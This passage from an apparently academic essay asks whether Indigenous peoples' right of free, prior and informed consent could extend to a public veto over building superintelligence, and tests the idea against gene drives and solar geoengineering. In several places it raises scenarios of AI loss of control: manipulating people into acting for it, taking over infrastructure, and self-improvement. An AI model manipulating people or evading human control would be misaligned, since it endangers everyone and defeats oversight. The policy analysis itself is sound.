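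Another doubt is whether great intelligence would bring great power. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council in 2026 describes the superintelligence that pessimists fear as a "quasi-magical entity". Even a system that outperformed every human at every cognitive task would need electricity, hardware and access to the world. Belshaw's *AIs and alignment with human values* discusses a similar argument by a writer named Dai, that the fear of AGI assumes people will choose to hand over decisions to AI and connect it to things like the power grid, when they could choose not to.

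Häggström answers that developers are already giving AI systems tools that act on the internet, and that a system without a body could persuade or manipulate people into acting for it. These points show that people might hand over power gradually or without noticing, but not that they would be unable to take it back.

People also disagree about whether present methods will lead to superintelligence at all. Häggström describes a common objection, that today's systems lack "real" intelligence, and replies that most arguments for it would also prove that humans lack it. This rebuts some bad arguments but does not show that present methods will succeed. His better evidence is researchers' finding that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has grown exponentially. He argues that the results will be astounding if this growth continues for a few more years, but he accepts that the timing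 is open to reasonable debate.

If the doubters are right that nobody can build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the companies' attempts will fail and the impact will never come. Requiring consent would still have drawbacks, since Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would forgo useful AI and impose costs on industry. The doubt makes the harm less likely but doesn't change its size, so how much the doubt matters depends on how the rule treats risk.

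People who expect AI to spread like an ordinary technology raise a different problem. Electricity took decades to change daily life almost everywhere, as firms rebuilt their factories and families wired their houses. No single power station had an impact as large as the whole change, and nobody held a right to refuse electricity for the world. If AI spreads the same way, each new system is more like the dirt road than the dam, and the premise about impact is false for all of them. Their combined impact could still be enormous, but a rule that scales consent to the size of each project would have trouble covering it, just as it has trouble with ten small logging concessions.

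### A certain harm and a small chance of a vast one

Suppose a government plans a dam that is certain to displace 4,000 people, and a company plans an AI system with a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. One way to compare them is by expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The dam's expected harm is 4,000 people displaced. The AI system's is eight billion times one in a million, or 8,000 deaths. By this measure the AI system is much worse.

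It looks different to the people concerned. Everyone in the valley will lose their home, while each person on earth faces a one in a million chance of dying. That is roughly the risk of a long car journey, and few people would claim a right to stop a project over it. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected toll rises to 80 million. Each person then faces the same odds that Häggström's taxi driver offered his passengers, and their claim to be asked for consent seems much stronger. It would be just as strong if the only people at risk were three passengers in the car. Putting more people at risk makes the decision more serious, but each person's reason to object comes from the risk they face themselves.

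Häggström does the same calculation for a one in a million chance of extinction and gives the 8,000 expected deaths serious weight, but doesn't treat them as decisive. Decision theorists have long disputed whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The result also depends heavily on whether future people count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that there could be 10<sup>16</sup> of them on earth. If the loss of their lives is included, the same one in a million chance has an expected toll of ten billion.

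In *Saramaka*, the Inter-American Court asked what a project would do to a particular people and their territory, rather than using expected harm. Suppose a road-building programme displaces 4,000 people scattered across a country, while a dam displaces a people of 4,000 from the only valley they have. Both displace the same number, but only the dam threatens a group's survival as a people. Expected harm can also be weighed against expected benefits, but the survival limit does not allow that trade.

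The difference partly helps the case for consent to superintelligence. A new kind of car that gave each of eight billion people a separate one in a million chance of dying would kill about 8,000 of them, but all the world's peoples would survive. The AI system has the same expected death toll, but it would kill either nobody or everybody. Only the AI system could end every people, including the Saramaka, so an approach concerned with the survival of peoples has a reason to treat it differently.

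But the Court never said how likely such an outcome must be. If consent is required only for projects that *would* have a major impact, as in paragraph 134 of the judgment, an AI system with a one per cent chance of catastrophe does not need it. If it is enough that a project *may* have a profound impact, as in paragraph 137, the system might need consent. But a rule based on possible harm needs a minimum probability, because "may", taken literally, covers nearly everything. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War.

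People disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept up to a two per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development, because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström puts the present risk at more than ten per cent and would accept only a lower one, but he doesn't say how much lower. Scher and colleagues consider ten per cent plainly unacceptable. They note that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

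That comparison is a good argument for strict safety rules, but a weaker one for consent. People who live near a reactor mostly rely on a regulator to keep the risk low, and don't each have a right to close it. Consent becomes more attractive when people can't agree on the risk. Someone then has to choose which estimate to act on, and the developers have an interest in a low one, as does the oil company that hires the firm to study its own project. Häggström would make developers prove that the risk is small before they release a system. Tauli-Corpuz likewise put the burden of proof on governments that want to go ahead without consent.

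The Inter-American Court's 2025 ruling on the Tagaeri and Taromenane gives some legal support for acting under uncertainty. But the Court relied on precaution because officials could not safely ask those peoples for consent, so the ruling supports prohibiting superintelligence more than it supports holding a vote on it.

Small risks also add up, so Häggström warns against applying Aaronson's two per cent to each new AI model separately. If every release carried an independent two per cent chance of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases (0.98<sup>35</sup> is about 0.49). A company could truthfully say that each release falls within the limit, much as a government can split a dam project into steps that each look small.

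People have taken a risk of this kind before. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on earth. Their colleagues checked the calculations, concluded that this was very unlikely, and went ahead without asking the public. Browne contrasts this with AI, where many leading scientists are warning that the danger is real. Häggström notes, however, that the physicists ended their written analysis by calling further work "highly desirable". If consent were required for any project that might kill everyone, however small the chance, they would have needed the world's permission for a secret wartime test.

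### Research, training or release

A dam is one project with a wall, a reservoir and a date on which the water rises. A superintelligent system would come out of years of research, large data centres, a training run and a period of testing before release. These affect different people, so whoever writes a rule requiring consent for "the project" has to specify which of them it covers.

Release is the step the public notices, and Häggström's main example is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5. OpenAI's 2023 text also called for strong public oversight of deployment decisions. A release affects users, workers and competitors. But if the danger is loss of control, consent at release could come too late, because companies must run a model to test it, which already exposes the testers to it. Häggström notes that a system good enough at manipulating people might begin with them.

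Seeking consent before training avoids that problem. Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement that would regulate training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller ones alone. The limit is strict, since by their figures training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum.

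The amount of computation is a measure of physical size, like the area of a reservoir. Inspectors can check it by tracking chips, which makes it much easier to apply than a word like "major". But it shares the weakness of other size measures, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. Better methods also let developers build more capable systems with the same computation, so a fixed limit protects less each year.

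That is why Scher and his colleagues would restrict some research too. A new training method may harm nobody when its inventor publishes it, but everyone may later live with the result, and nobody can withdraw the knowledge. Requiring consent from everyone an idea might eventually affect would stop a great deal of harmless work, so they would ban only research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify.

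City Journal reports that a bill from Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, would give local communities a veto over new data centres. This veto is close to the right that Indigenous peoples hold over a mine, since both belong to a community and concern a particular place. A town that refuses a data centre protects itself from noise and higher electricity bills, but if the company builds in the next state, the town still faces whatever risk the finished system poses.

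The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz avoids choosing between these steps. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he reads the 2025 Statement as opposing any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence, such as a training run, an experiment or a decision to let an AI system improve itself. This reading applies the requirement to the actions that carry the risk and exempts most research. But someone must know in advance which action might directly cause superintelligence, and the developers who know most about that also want to proceed.

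Anaya advises involving people at the planning stage, before anyone divides an oil field into wells, and the same approach might get around this problem. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence, so the public could decide on that aim now, before anyone knows which training run will achieve it.

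## Whether the reasons for the rule extend to everyone

The argument's second premise is that the reason for requiring consent extends beyond Indigenous and tribal peoples. Courts and rapporteurs have given at least five reasons: consent protects a people's survival, respects its property, lets it determine its own future, helps repair a history of imposed decisions, and makes up for its weak position in ordinary politics. To support the premise, a reason must apply to people who are not Indigenous and explain why a larger impact calls for consent when a smaller one calls only for consultation.

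### Five reasons for requiring consent

Of the reasons for the rule, survival best explains why size matters, because a large project is more likely to break the tie between a people and its land. Whether this reason extends to everyone depends on what superintelligence would do. If it killed everybody, it would end every people, so a Dane would have the same reason to object as a Saramaka.

The case is weaker if people keep control of the technology and it only changes how they live. In *A New Dawn over the Land*, Gilbert and Doyle describe an Indigenous people's tie to its territory as one that spans generations. Their ancestors lived there before the colonisers came, they live there now, and they are determined to pass the land on. Danes may love Denmark just as much. But railways and television changed their way of life, and few people think the Danes should have had a right to refuse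 television.

Survival may also justify a stricter rule than consent. If a project were certain to kill everyone, a government should forbid it even if most people voted for it, because the majority has no right to give up the lives of the rest. A right to consent makes more sense for a *risk* of extinction, which some people might reasonably accept in return for large benefits.

The Inter-American Court based the rule on the right to property, but that right doesn't explain why size matters, since a homeowner can refuse to have a stranger's shed in her garden as well as a stranger's tower. It is also hard to say what property a superintelligence project would take from the public. The best candidate is data. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: The Right to AI* that society produces the data on which companies train AI systems, and should own and manage it collectively.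 If they are right, a company that trains a system on the public's writing resembles one that cuts the Saramaka's timber.

That comparison is a better argument for a share of the profits, which the Saramaka judgment also requires, than for a right to refuse superintelligence. A company could train its system on data it had paid for, or that other AI systems had generated, and the danger would be the same. But Mushkani and colleagues also appeal to democratic legitimacy. They want communities to have real power over AI, and they warn that participation can become a token exercise.

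Of the reasons for the rule, self-determination extends most clearly beyond Indigenous peoples, because the two UN covenants give it to all peoples. But most peoples exercise it through a state. If superintelligence needed the consent of the Danish people, their parliament could presumably give it, and a Dane who disagreed would have no further right to refuse.

Self-determination also does not normally explain why size matters, since a people that controls its own development should be able to decide about roads as well as dams. It explains this only for the most extreme projects. If people lost control of a superintelligence, no people could decide its own political status or development again, so there is a good case for asking a people before risking its power to make every later decision.

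The history of imposed decisions cannot support a right for everyone, because not everyone has that history. Gilbert and Doyle recount how international law first recognised a right to acquire Indigenous territory by conquest. It later treated the inhabitants as if they did not legally exist, which made their land *terra nullius*, or land belonging to nobody. Australia's High Court rejected that idea only in 1992. The Expert Mechanism's study of consent for the UN Human Rights Council bases consent partly on the right to be free from racial discrimination. These are reasons to protect particular peoples from particular wrongs. A formerly colonised country might see an imposed American technology as a continuation of that history, but Americans could not make that complaint. The history also doesn't explain why a project's size matters, because governments imposed small decisions as well as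 large ones.

Weak representation helps to explain the rule, because being outvoted is more serious when the stakes are higher. A minority that loses a vote over a road can try to win the next one, but it can't win back a valley flooded for a reservoir. It is harder to say whether this reason applies to the general public, since in a democracy the public is supposed to be the group that outvotes others.

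### Effects that everyone feels alike

Anaya's 2009 report contains a serious objection to extending the rule. In paragraph 43, the special duty to consult applies only to effects "not felt by others in society", and in paragraph 42 Anaya left the general public to ordinary democratic processes. A technology that affected everyone alike would seem to fall under paragraph 42.

A dam that floods only Saramaka villages triggers the duty because it affects the Saramaka differently from other people. If a superintelligence killed everyone in Suriname, the Saramaka would die along with the civil servants in Paramaribo, the capital, so the effect would not be differentiated and the duty would not apply. On this test, spreading a harm evenly across the whole population removes the reason for special treatment, however terrible the harm is. The argument for consent to superintelligence assumes instead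 that a wider impact strengthens the claim to it.

Superintelligence might also affect some peoples differently from others. For example, a company might want to draw water for a data centre from a lake that a people holds sacred, or to train a system on recordings of that people's ceremonies. The duty to consult would then give those peoples a claim over parts of the project, but would not give humanity a claim over all of it.

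Supporters of the extension can reply that Anaya's reasons are broader than his test. In paragraph 41, he based the duty partly on popular sovereignty and government by consent. Popular sovereignty, the idea that a government's authority comes from the people it governs, is not specific to Indigenous peoples.

This shows that everyone should have a say, but not that everyone should have a right to refuse. In ordinary politics, government by consent means that citizens can choose and remove their rulers, but those who voted against the government still have to live under its laws. Anaya drew much the same conclusion, and asked for more only where elected representatives fail a people.

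Democratic institutions may fail most of humanity in this case. If a company builds superintelligence in California, the people who can vote on American law make up less than 5 per cent of those it would affect. The Saramaka can vote in Surinamese elections, though other voters outnumber them, but no one in Suriname can vote in American elections. Anaya's advice to rely on democracy assumes that it adequately represents the public's interests, but American democracy is not designed to represent foreigners.

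Foreigners have governments that can negotiate for them. Suriname can sign a treaty or complain at the United Nations, though it has little leverage over the United States. An Indigenous people usually can't do either, because the state that represents it abroad is the one that wants to build the dam. So foreigners have less representation than an Indigenous minority within the country making the decision, but more outside it.

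The decision may also never reach a legislature. A company needs a concession to mine on Indigenous land, so the state can consult the people before granting one. A company that wants to train a more capable AI system may need planning permission for a data centre, but in most countries it needs nobody's permission to attempt superintelligence. Even that country's citizens then have no decision to vote or comment on. International law doesn't fill this gap because, as Anaya acknowledged, it mostly places human rights duties on states, not directly on companies.

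He did think companies had a practical reason to respect those rights, because ignoring them causes delays and extra costs. He also warned that even government programmes meant to help Indigenous peoples can fail without their "buy-in" from the start, a term that now appears in the Statement on Superintelligence. The practical reason for companies is weaker in the case of AI. Neighbours can block the roads that a mine needs, but an AI company can train a system with the cooperation of almost none of the people it might later affect.

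These replies show that ordinary democracy, as it now works, would leave out most of the people affected. But they support a remedy closer to ordinary democracy than to FPIC. A law requiring a licence for superintelligence would put the decision before a legislature, and a treaty would give other countries a part in it. Someone who wants the stronger right to refuse still has to explain why these measures would not be enough.

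### Consent as authority over a territory

The argument from large projects depends on the premise that people's right to refuse a project comes from its impact. Gilbert and Doyle describe a rival view, which they associate with many Indigenous peoples. On this view, a people's authority over its territory entitles it to refuse any project there, regardless of size.

They find support in Article 32 of the UN Declaration, which refers to consent for "any project" affecting a people's land, however small the effect. During the drafting, states tried and failed to replace the word "obtain" with "seek". Barelli, by contrast, reads the same drafting history as ruling out a general veto.

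Barelli's reading is the safer account of what states accepted, but the territorial view may better explain why anyone should have the right. Under the principle of permanent sovereignty over natural resources, a people controls the resources in its territory, but most states claim the minerals underground. Gilbert and Doyle suggest that consent could be a compromise. The people would not necessarily own the minerals, but nobody could dig them up without their consent.

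American law already makes the right to refuse a project depend partly on whose land it is. Doyle, in *The evolving duty to consult and obtain free prior and informed consent*, explains that under a 1938 act a mining lease on a reservation needs the tribal council's consent as well as federal approval. Reservations and other tribal lands cover about 48 million acres. Another 628 million acres that the United States took from tribes without their consent are now federal or public land, where the government has to consult the tribes but does not clearly need their agreement. A modest mine inside a reservation therefore needs consent, while a huge one on a sacred site outside it may not. Doyle does not defend this boundary, since the land outside it includes most of the tribes' historical and spiritual places.

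The territorial view also avoids the dispute over who judges a project's impact, which Gilbert and Doyle would otherwise settle by letting Indigenous peoples decide when a project needs their consent. The main dispute would instead be over where the territory ends, but that can be just as bitter.

If this view is right, the argument for consent to superintelligence loses its starting point. A project's size would not create the right to refuse it, so greater size could not extend that right to new holders. Suppose a woman refuses to let a company put a shed in her garden. She may also refuse a tower there, but it doesn't follow that everyone who can see the tower may refuse it, because her right comes from owning the garden. The neighbours may have other good grounds to object, such as the shadow the tower casts. Similarly, a people's right to refuse a dam on its land does not give that right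 to people who have no authority over the land.

Combining the two views would not make the argument work. On the combined view, authority over territory gives a people a claim, and the project's size determines when that claim outweighs the state's competing claim to govern the same land. Size then only decides between parties that already have authority over the land. This view may still be the best description of the Saramaka judgment, which began with property and brought in the scale of the project later.

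A better defence is that superintelligence would enter everyone's territory. If people lost control of such a system, it might run factories, power stations and weapons in every country without local permission. Each people could then object, as the Saramaka do, that an outsider was taking over its land. This argument doesn't need the sliding scale. It works well for loss of control, but badly for a system that stays in California and changes the price of translation in Lisbon. If that effect counted as entering Portugal's territory, every country could refuse any foreign invention that competed with its workers.

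It would also give each people a separate right to refuse, so any one of them could stop the project for all the others. Gilbert and Doyle note that Indigenous peoples themselves accept that they have to respect other peoples' right to self-determination when they exercise their own. A people that wanted superintelligence, perhaps to treat diseases that are killing its children, could complain that another people was deciding its future.

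### The all-affected principle

The premise might not need support from Indigenous rights. Political theorists have long discussed the *all-affected principle*, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Warren (2017) expresses the intuition behind it in *The All Affected Interests Principle*: "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life."

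Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to the maxim that Samuel applied to AI, which comes from the Codex of Justinian, a collection of Roman law. They translate it as "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." The word "similarly", which Samuel's version lacks, makes the maxim cover decisions that affect everyone in the same way, the case that Anaya's test leaves out.

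Theorists disagree about who counts as affected. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that the principle is circular. Suppose a town is choosing a site for a chemical plant. The people affected are those who live near the site, but the town can't identify them until it has chosen the site, and the choice depends on who gets to vote. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Applied fully, this would give everyone in the world a vote, at least through representatives, on nearly everything.

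Many readers take that as a reason to reject the principle. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one but leaves the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing the boundaries of democratic communities. Fung and Gray recall that the American political scientist Robert Dahl raised a similar worry. Dahl's Latin American friend had suggested, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in United States elections because the results affected them so much.

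Superintelligence avoids most of this trouble. If it might kill everyone, everyone is affected on any reasonable definition, so there is no boundary to work out. But because the danger is uncertain, it still matters whether the principle covers people who are only *possibly* affected. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, list this among the questions any complete version of the principle must answer.

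Angell and Huseby also offer a reason why size should matter. They argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how far the decision affects her interests. In a vote on a dam, a family that would lose its home should count for more than one whose electricity would become slightly cheaper. This resembles the sliding scale, but it has an awkward result for superintelligence, because a person's share of the decision shrinks as the harm reaches more people. Each of 4,000 villagers who would all lose their homes has one four-thousandth of the decision, while each of eight billion people facing the same risk of death has one eight-billionth. More severe harm strengthens a person's claim only against people with less at stake.

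The principle also supports something weaker than consent. Fung and Gray count speaking at a council meeting, marching in protest, and a rule requiring officials to review how a decision affects others as forms of influence. A person with all these forms of influence may still be unable to stop the project, and even a vote gives only a chance of being on the winning side.

Superintelligence may also not be a matter that should go to a vote. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin argues that the all-affected principle determines only who should vote on matters that we settle by voting. Other principles must determine which matters those are, such as limited government, the idea that some choices are private and the public should stay out of them. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, had likewise argued that an ideal democracy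 could extend the vote to everyone but should still limit what they vote on. A company could claim that its research is a private choice. The claim is weak if the research puts other people's lives at risk, but then it is the risk, rather than the all-affected principle, that makes the research a public matter.

The all-affected principle also treats accepting and refusing the technology alike. If the world refuses to build superintelligence, this affects a patient whose only hope is a drug it might discover. Under the principle, the patient's interest in going ahead counts along with everyone else's interest in staying alive. A rule of consent, by contrast, favours the existing situation, because the project cannot proceed until the people agree. Someone who wants people to be able to refuse superintelligence therefore needs a reason to treat building it differently from not building it.

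### The right not to be put at risk

Theories about imposing risk supply such a reason. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a harm they did not choose, whereas if it built nothing, they would face only the dangers they already had. Each person can object to this on their own behalf, whether or not they belong to a people or own land.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm can still violate someone's rights. One answer he considered is that an act violates them once its expected harm passes a fixed value. This works like a sliding scale for individuals, since a small chance of death and a large chance of a broken leg might both pass the threshold. Nozick doubted that a theory of natural rights could give a principled way to set that threshold. The Inter-American Court had the same difficulty with the word "major".

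Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would avoid the need for thresholds, but the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that it would also give every member of society a veto over actions that expose them to risk. A single pedestrian's objection could stop people from driving to work, and a fire brigade would need permission from everyone along its route.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) therefore starts from a weaker right. He holds that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it. On his account, others may expose a person to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving meets this test reasonably well, because drivers put one another at risk and all of them gain from having roads.

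Superintelligence fits the test badly at present. A few companies would impose the risk and collect most of the early profits. A farmer in Suriname would face the same chance of extinction as a shareholder in California, without imposing any comparable risk on the shareholder. The companies can answer that cures and cheap energy would eventually benefit the farmer too. If they guaranteed her a fair share of the benefits and kept the risk very low, they might meet Hansson's conditions.

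They might also do so without asking her. Hansson's test is whether the system is fair and good for each person, which an outsider could try to judge. Asking people is often the best way to find out whether an arrangement benefits them, and it makes the companies less likely to judge in their own favor. But the right to refuse would then be a safeguard for fairness. Anaya similarly came to see Indigenous consent as a safeguard for other rights.

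Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, argued in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) that introducing a new technology into society is a kind of experiment, because nobody can know all its effects beforehand. Doctors need each patient's informed consent before an experiment, but developers of a technology that affects a whole society cannot get that from everyone, so van de Poel proposed a longer list of conditions. Democratically legitimate bodies should approve the experiment, the people subject to it should be able to influence it and withdraw from it, and the developers should scale it up gradually and contain possible harm.

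This is why an experiment's size matters, and why its reversibility matters even more. A town can try driverless buses on one street and withdraw them if they hit someone, but if people lose control of a superintelligence, nobody can withdraw from the experiment or end it. Public approval would satisfy one of van de Poel's conditions but leave the others unmet, so his framework may support postponing the experiment until developers can contain it.

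Of the reasons considered here, the right not to be put at risk extends most easily to everyone and best explains why severe impacts need stronger agreement. It could support the second premise without relying on the law on Indigenous peoples. The law would then serve only as evidence that courts can require consent for projects that endanger what people depend on, and that such a requirement is hard to apply and easy to evade.

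### The objection to borrowing FPIC

Campaigners who want the public's consent to superintelligence could call it free, prior and informed consent. The name would bring detailed standards and some moral authority. But using the name for every public might weaken the right for the peoples who won it.

Institutions have already weakened the term "free, prior and informed consent" by changing what it means. According to Gilbert and Doyle, two reviews commissioned by the World Bank strongly recommended that it require consent. The Bank instead adopted "free, prior and informed *consultation*", which has the same initials, and asked that it lead to "broad community support". The Bank's own ombudsman found its method of determining that support ambiguous. The Bank's private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation, maintained that this consultation was "functionally equivalent" to consent.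 The Asian Development Bank did use the word "consent", but defined it as broad community support. After years of pressure, the International Finance Corporation adopted consent requirements for certain projects in 2012, and the World Bank did so in 2016.

"Broad community support" is close to the "strong public buy-in" in the Statement on Superintelligence. Neither phrase specifies how much support is enough or who measures it. If campaigners described buy-in as FPIC, a mining ministry could cite a favourable opinion poll after an Indigenous people had refused a project, and claim to have met the same standard. The United States already interprets FPIC loosely. Doyle recounts that when it endorsed the UN Declaration in 2010, it took the provisions on consent to require meaningful consultation with tribal leaders but not necessarily their agreement.

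An article in Rural 21 warns that consent becomes a box-ticking exercise when states and companies separate it from Indigenous peoples' self-governance and their territorial and cultural rights. Doyle argues in his book that consent derives from those rights. Extending FPIC to everyone would also separate it from self-governance and those rights, because the world's population has no common territory and no customary institutions through which to answer.

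*Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012), by Eve Tuck, who is Unangax̂, and K. Wayne Yang, similarly objects to using "decolonisation" for any effort to improve schools or society. Tuck and Yang use the word to mean the return of Indigenous land and life, and argue that using it more widely lets people feel they have decolonised something while keeping the land. They were not discussing FPIC, but that term could be misused in the same way. A government might take pride in asking the public about AI while licensing a copper mine for the data centres on land whose owners had refused.

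A universal right might also be used against Indigenous peoples. In 2006 Australia, New Zealand and the United States objected to an absolute right of consent "applicable uniquely to indigenous peoples". That objection would no longer apply if everyone held the right together and a majority decided, but Indigenous peoples would lose much of their protection, because FPIC exists largely to stop others from outvoting them. In a vote of eight billion people, the Saramaka would have about 0.0004 per cent of the votes, and the majority could approve a project that destroyed their forest.

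General rights have, however, helped Indigenous peoples before. The Inter-American Court based the Saramaka's right on a right to property that belongs to everyone. If more people came to expect a say over dangerous projects, they might find it less strange that a people can refuse a dam. But they can expect a say without calling it FPIC. Campaigners could ask for public consent to superintelligence on the ground that it puts everyone at risk, and state that this consent does not replace a people's right to refuse a mine or a data centre on its own land.

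## Gene drives and solar geoengineering as tests of the extension

Like superintelligence, gene drives and solar geoengineering could affect people far from where they are first used. Gene drives could change a wild species across a continent, and solar geoengineering could cool the whole planet. Researchers have planned or taken early outdoor steps towards both, and in each case people have demanded consent. These cases show what happens when the demand for consent extends beyond a single territory.

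### What countries agreed on gene drives

An animal normally passes a given gene variant to about half of its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. Scientists could use one to spread a trait such as infertility through a wild population, even though the trait harms the animals that carry it.

In November 2018, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that almost every country has joined, adopted decision 14/19. It calls on governments to consider releasing organisms with engineered gene drives only if scientists have assessed the risks of the particular release and measures to limit any harm are in place.

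The Convention on Biological Diversity's decision, *Synthetic biology*, adds a condition about consent. "Where appropriate", it calls for the "prior and informed consent", the "free, prior and informed consent" or the "approval and involvement" of "potentially affected indigenous peoples and local communities". Governments meet the condition if they have "sought or obtained" this consent or approval, "where applicable in accordance with national circumstances and legislation".

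These qualifiers give a government several ways around a refusal. It can decide that consent is not appropriate in the circumstances, or point to a national law that does not require it. It can choose "approval and involvement" over FPIC. Because the wording is "sought or obtained", it can also ask for consent, fail to get it and go ahead anyway.

In other ways the decision is broader than *Saramaka*. It includes local communities, so a government might have to ask a farming village that makes no claim to be Indigenous. It also covers experimental releases and sets no minimum size. An expert group had advised that consent "might be warranted" because so much about gene drives is uncertain, whereas the Inter-American Court looked at how large the effects would be.

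Campaigners did not get the moratorium they wanted, but Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that they hailed the decision as a landmark. GMWatch, which opposes genetic engineering, overstated the decision by telling its readers that governments "must seek the approval" of affected communities, leaving out every qualifier. Supporters of the research thought the technology already had enough rules. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024) argued that further assessment of gene drives under the Convention would be "duplicative". That may be true of risk assessment, but the consent clause is vague enough that more guidance would help.

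### Village agreement in Burkina Faso

The best-known attempt to develop gene drives for wild release is Target Malaria, a research consortium led by Imperial College London and funded largely by the Gates Foundation. Scientists formed it in 2012 to develop genetic methods of controlling the mosquitoes that carry malaria, according to Target Malaria (2025). Its partners included a national health research institute in Burkina Faso.

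In July 2025 the country's biosafety and environmental agencies approved a release of genetically modified mosquitoes, and a health ethics committee agreed. Target Malaria reported that the communities at its field sites had also agreed to the work there. On 11 August it made one small release. The mosquitoes had a "male bias" modification, meant to make most of their offspring male, and males do not bite. They carried no gene drive, so the modification should gradually disappear from the wild population.

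Opponents dispute that the villagers gave real consent. In 2018, GMWatch claimed that villagers had not been consulted. The African Centre for Biodiversity (2025), which campaigns against genetically modified organisms, alleged that the project's consent work had relied on intimidation and false promises and had divided communities. If so, the consent was neither free nor informed. But both groups oppose the technology, and the report that villagers agreed comes from the project that needed their agreement, so an independent record of the village meetings would be better evidence than either.

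Even a perfect village meeting in Souroukoudingan, where the release took place, could have settled only whether to release insects whose modification would stay nearby and die out. The residents could not consent for everyone affected by the gene-drive mosquito that the research may lead to, because it might spread into Mali or Ghana, where people would have to live with it too, as would children not yet born. Asking one village at a time cannot produce the consent of all these people before the first release.

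Decision 14/19 does not close this gap. Its consent clause covers organisms that *contain* gene drives, so read literally it did not apply to the mosquitoes released in August 2025. GMWatch had treated such releases as a step towards gene drives and thought the clause might apply immediately.

The government ended the project within two weeks of the release. According to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*, officials sealed the facilities on 18 August, and the research ministry then announced that all activities had stopped and that it would destroy the remaining samples. A national coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release, but the decision was also part of a wider campaign against non-governmental organisations. EWN's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025), an Agence France-Presse report, called Target Malaria the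 latest to come under pressure from the country's military rulers. In May 2026, Brandspur's *Burkina Faso Shuts Down Gates-Backed Malaria Project Over Sovereignty And Ecological Concerns* (2026) still described the project as terminated.

This reverses the usual situation in the law on Indigenous peoples, where a state wants a project and a community may refuse it. If Target Malaria's account is right, the villages accepted the project and the state refused it. Consent rules do not prevent that, because a community's right to refuse a project does not entitle it to have the project. Since the government came to power in a coup, it is hard to argue that the people of Burkina Faso refused through it.

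Refusing also does harm if the technology would have saved lives. But Burkina Faso has other ways to fight malaria. TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025* reports that the health minister credited the decline to mosquito nets, preventive medicine and vaccination, among other things. This makes waiting easier to defend, though one good year doesn't show that the country could do without a gene drive.

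### A balloon over Kiruna

Solar geoengineering would cool the earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In one version, aircraft would spread tiny particles in the stratosphere, imitating a large volcanic eruption. The particles soon fall, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. According to Scientific American, if the spraying stopped suddenly, temperatures could rise fast enough to threaten life on earth.

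The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a plan by Harvard scientists to study such particles. The Keutsch Group, the laboratory that led it, proposed to send a balloon up about 20 kilometres and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, probably calcium carbonate, the mineral in chalk. Instruments would then measure how the particles behaved in a plume about a kilometre long and a hundred metres wide. If the team used sulphates instead, it would release less sulphate than an airliner does in a minute of flight.

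The flight that caused the dispute was smaller still and would have released nothing. The team wanted to launch the balloon from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021 to test its propellers, power supply and communications. Physically, it would have resembled the more than 300 balloons that flew in the stratosphere in 2019.

Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, whose herders brought the *Länsman* case against Finland. The Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, learned of the flight from an Indigenous campaign network. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?*, a 2023 study of the dispute, nobody from Harvard had told the Council. In February 2021 the Council and three Swedish environmental groups sent Harvard's advisory committee an open letter asking it to cancel the flight.

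The letter, the Saami Council's *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (2021), complained that the team had arranged the flight without talking to the Saami, the Swedish government or the Swedish public, and that almost everyone on the committee was from the United States. Better consultation alone would not have satisfied the signatories, who saw "no acceptable reasons" for allowing the project in Sweden or anywhere else and wanted such research to stop unless there was "full, global consensus" that the technology was acceptable.

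In a later petition, *Support the Indigenous peoples voices*, the Saami Council accepted that the Kiruna balloon tests would be small and might have little or no effect on the surroundings. It still opposed them as a first step towards making the technology legitimate. It also objected to the idea of controlling the atmosphere, which conflicts with Saami teaching that people are part of nature and should adapt to it.

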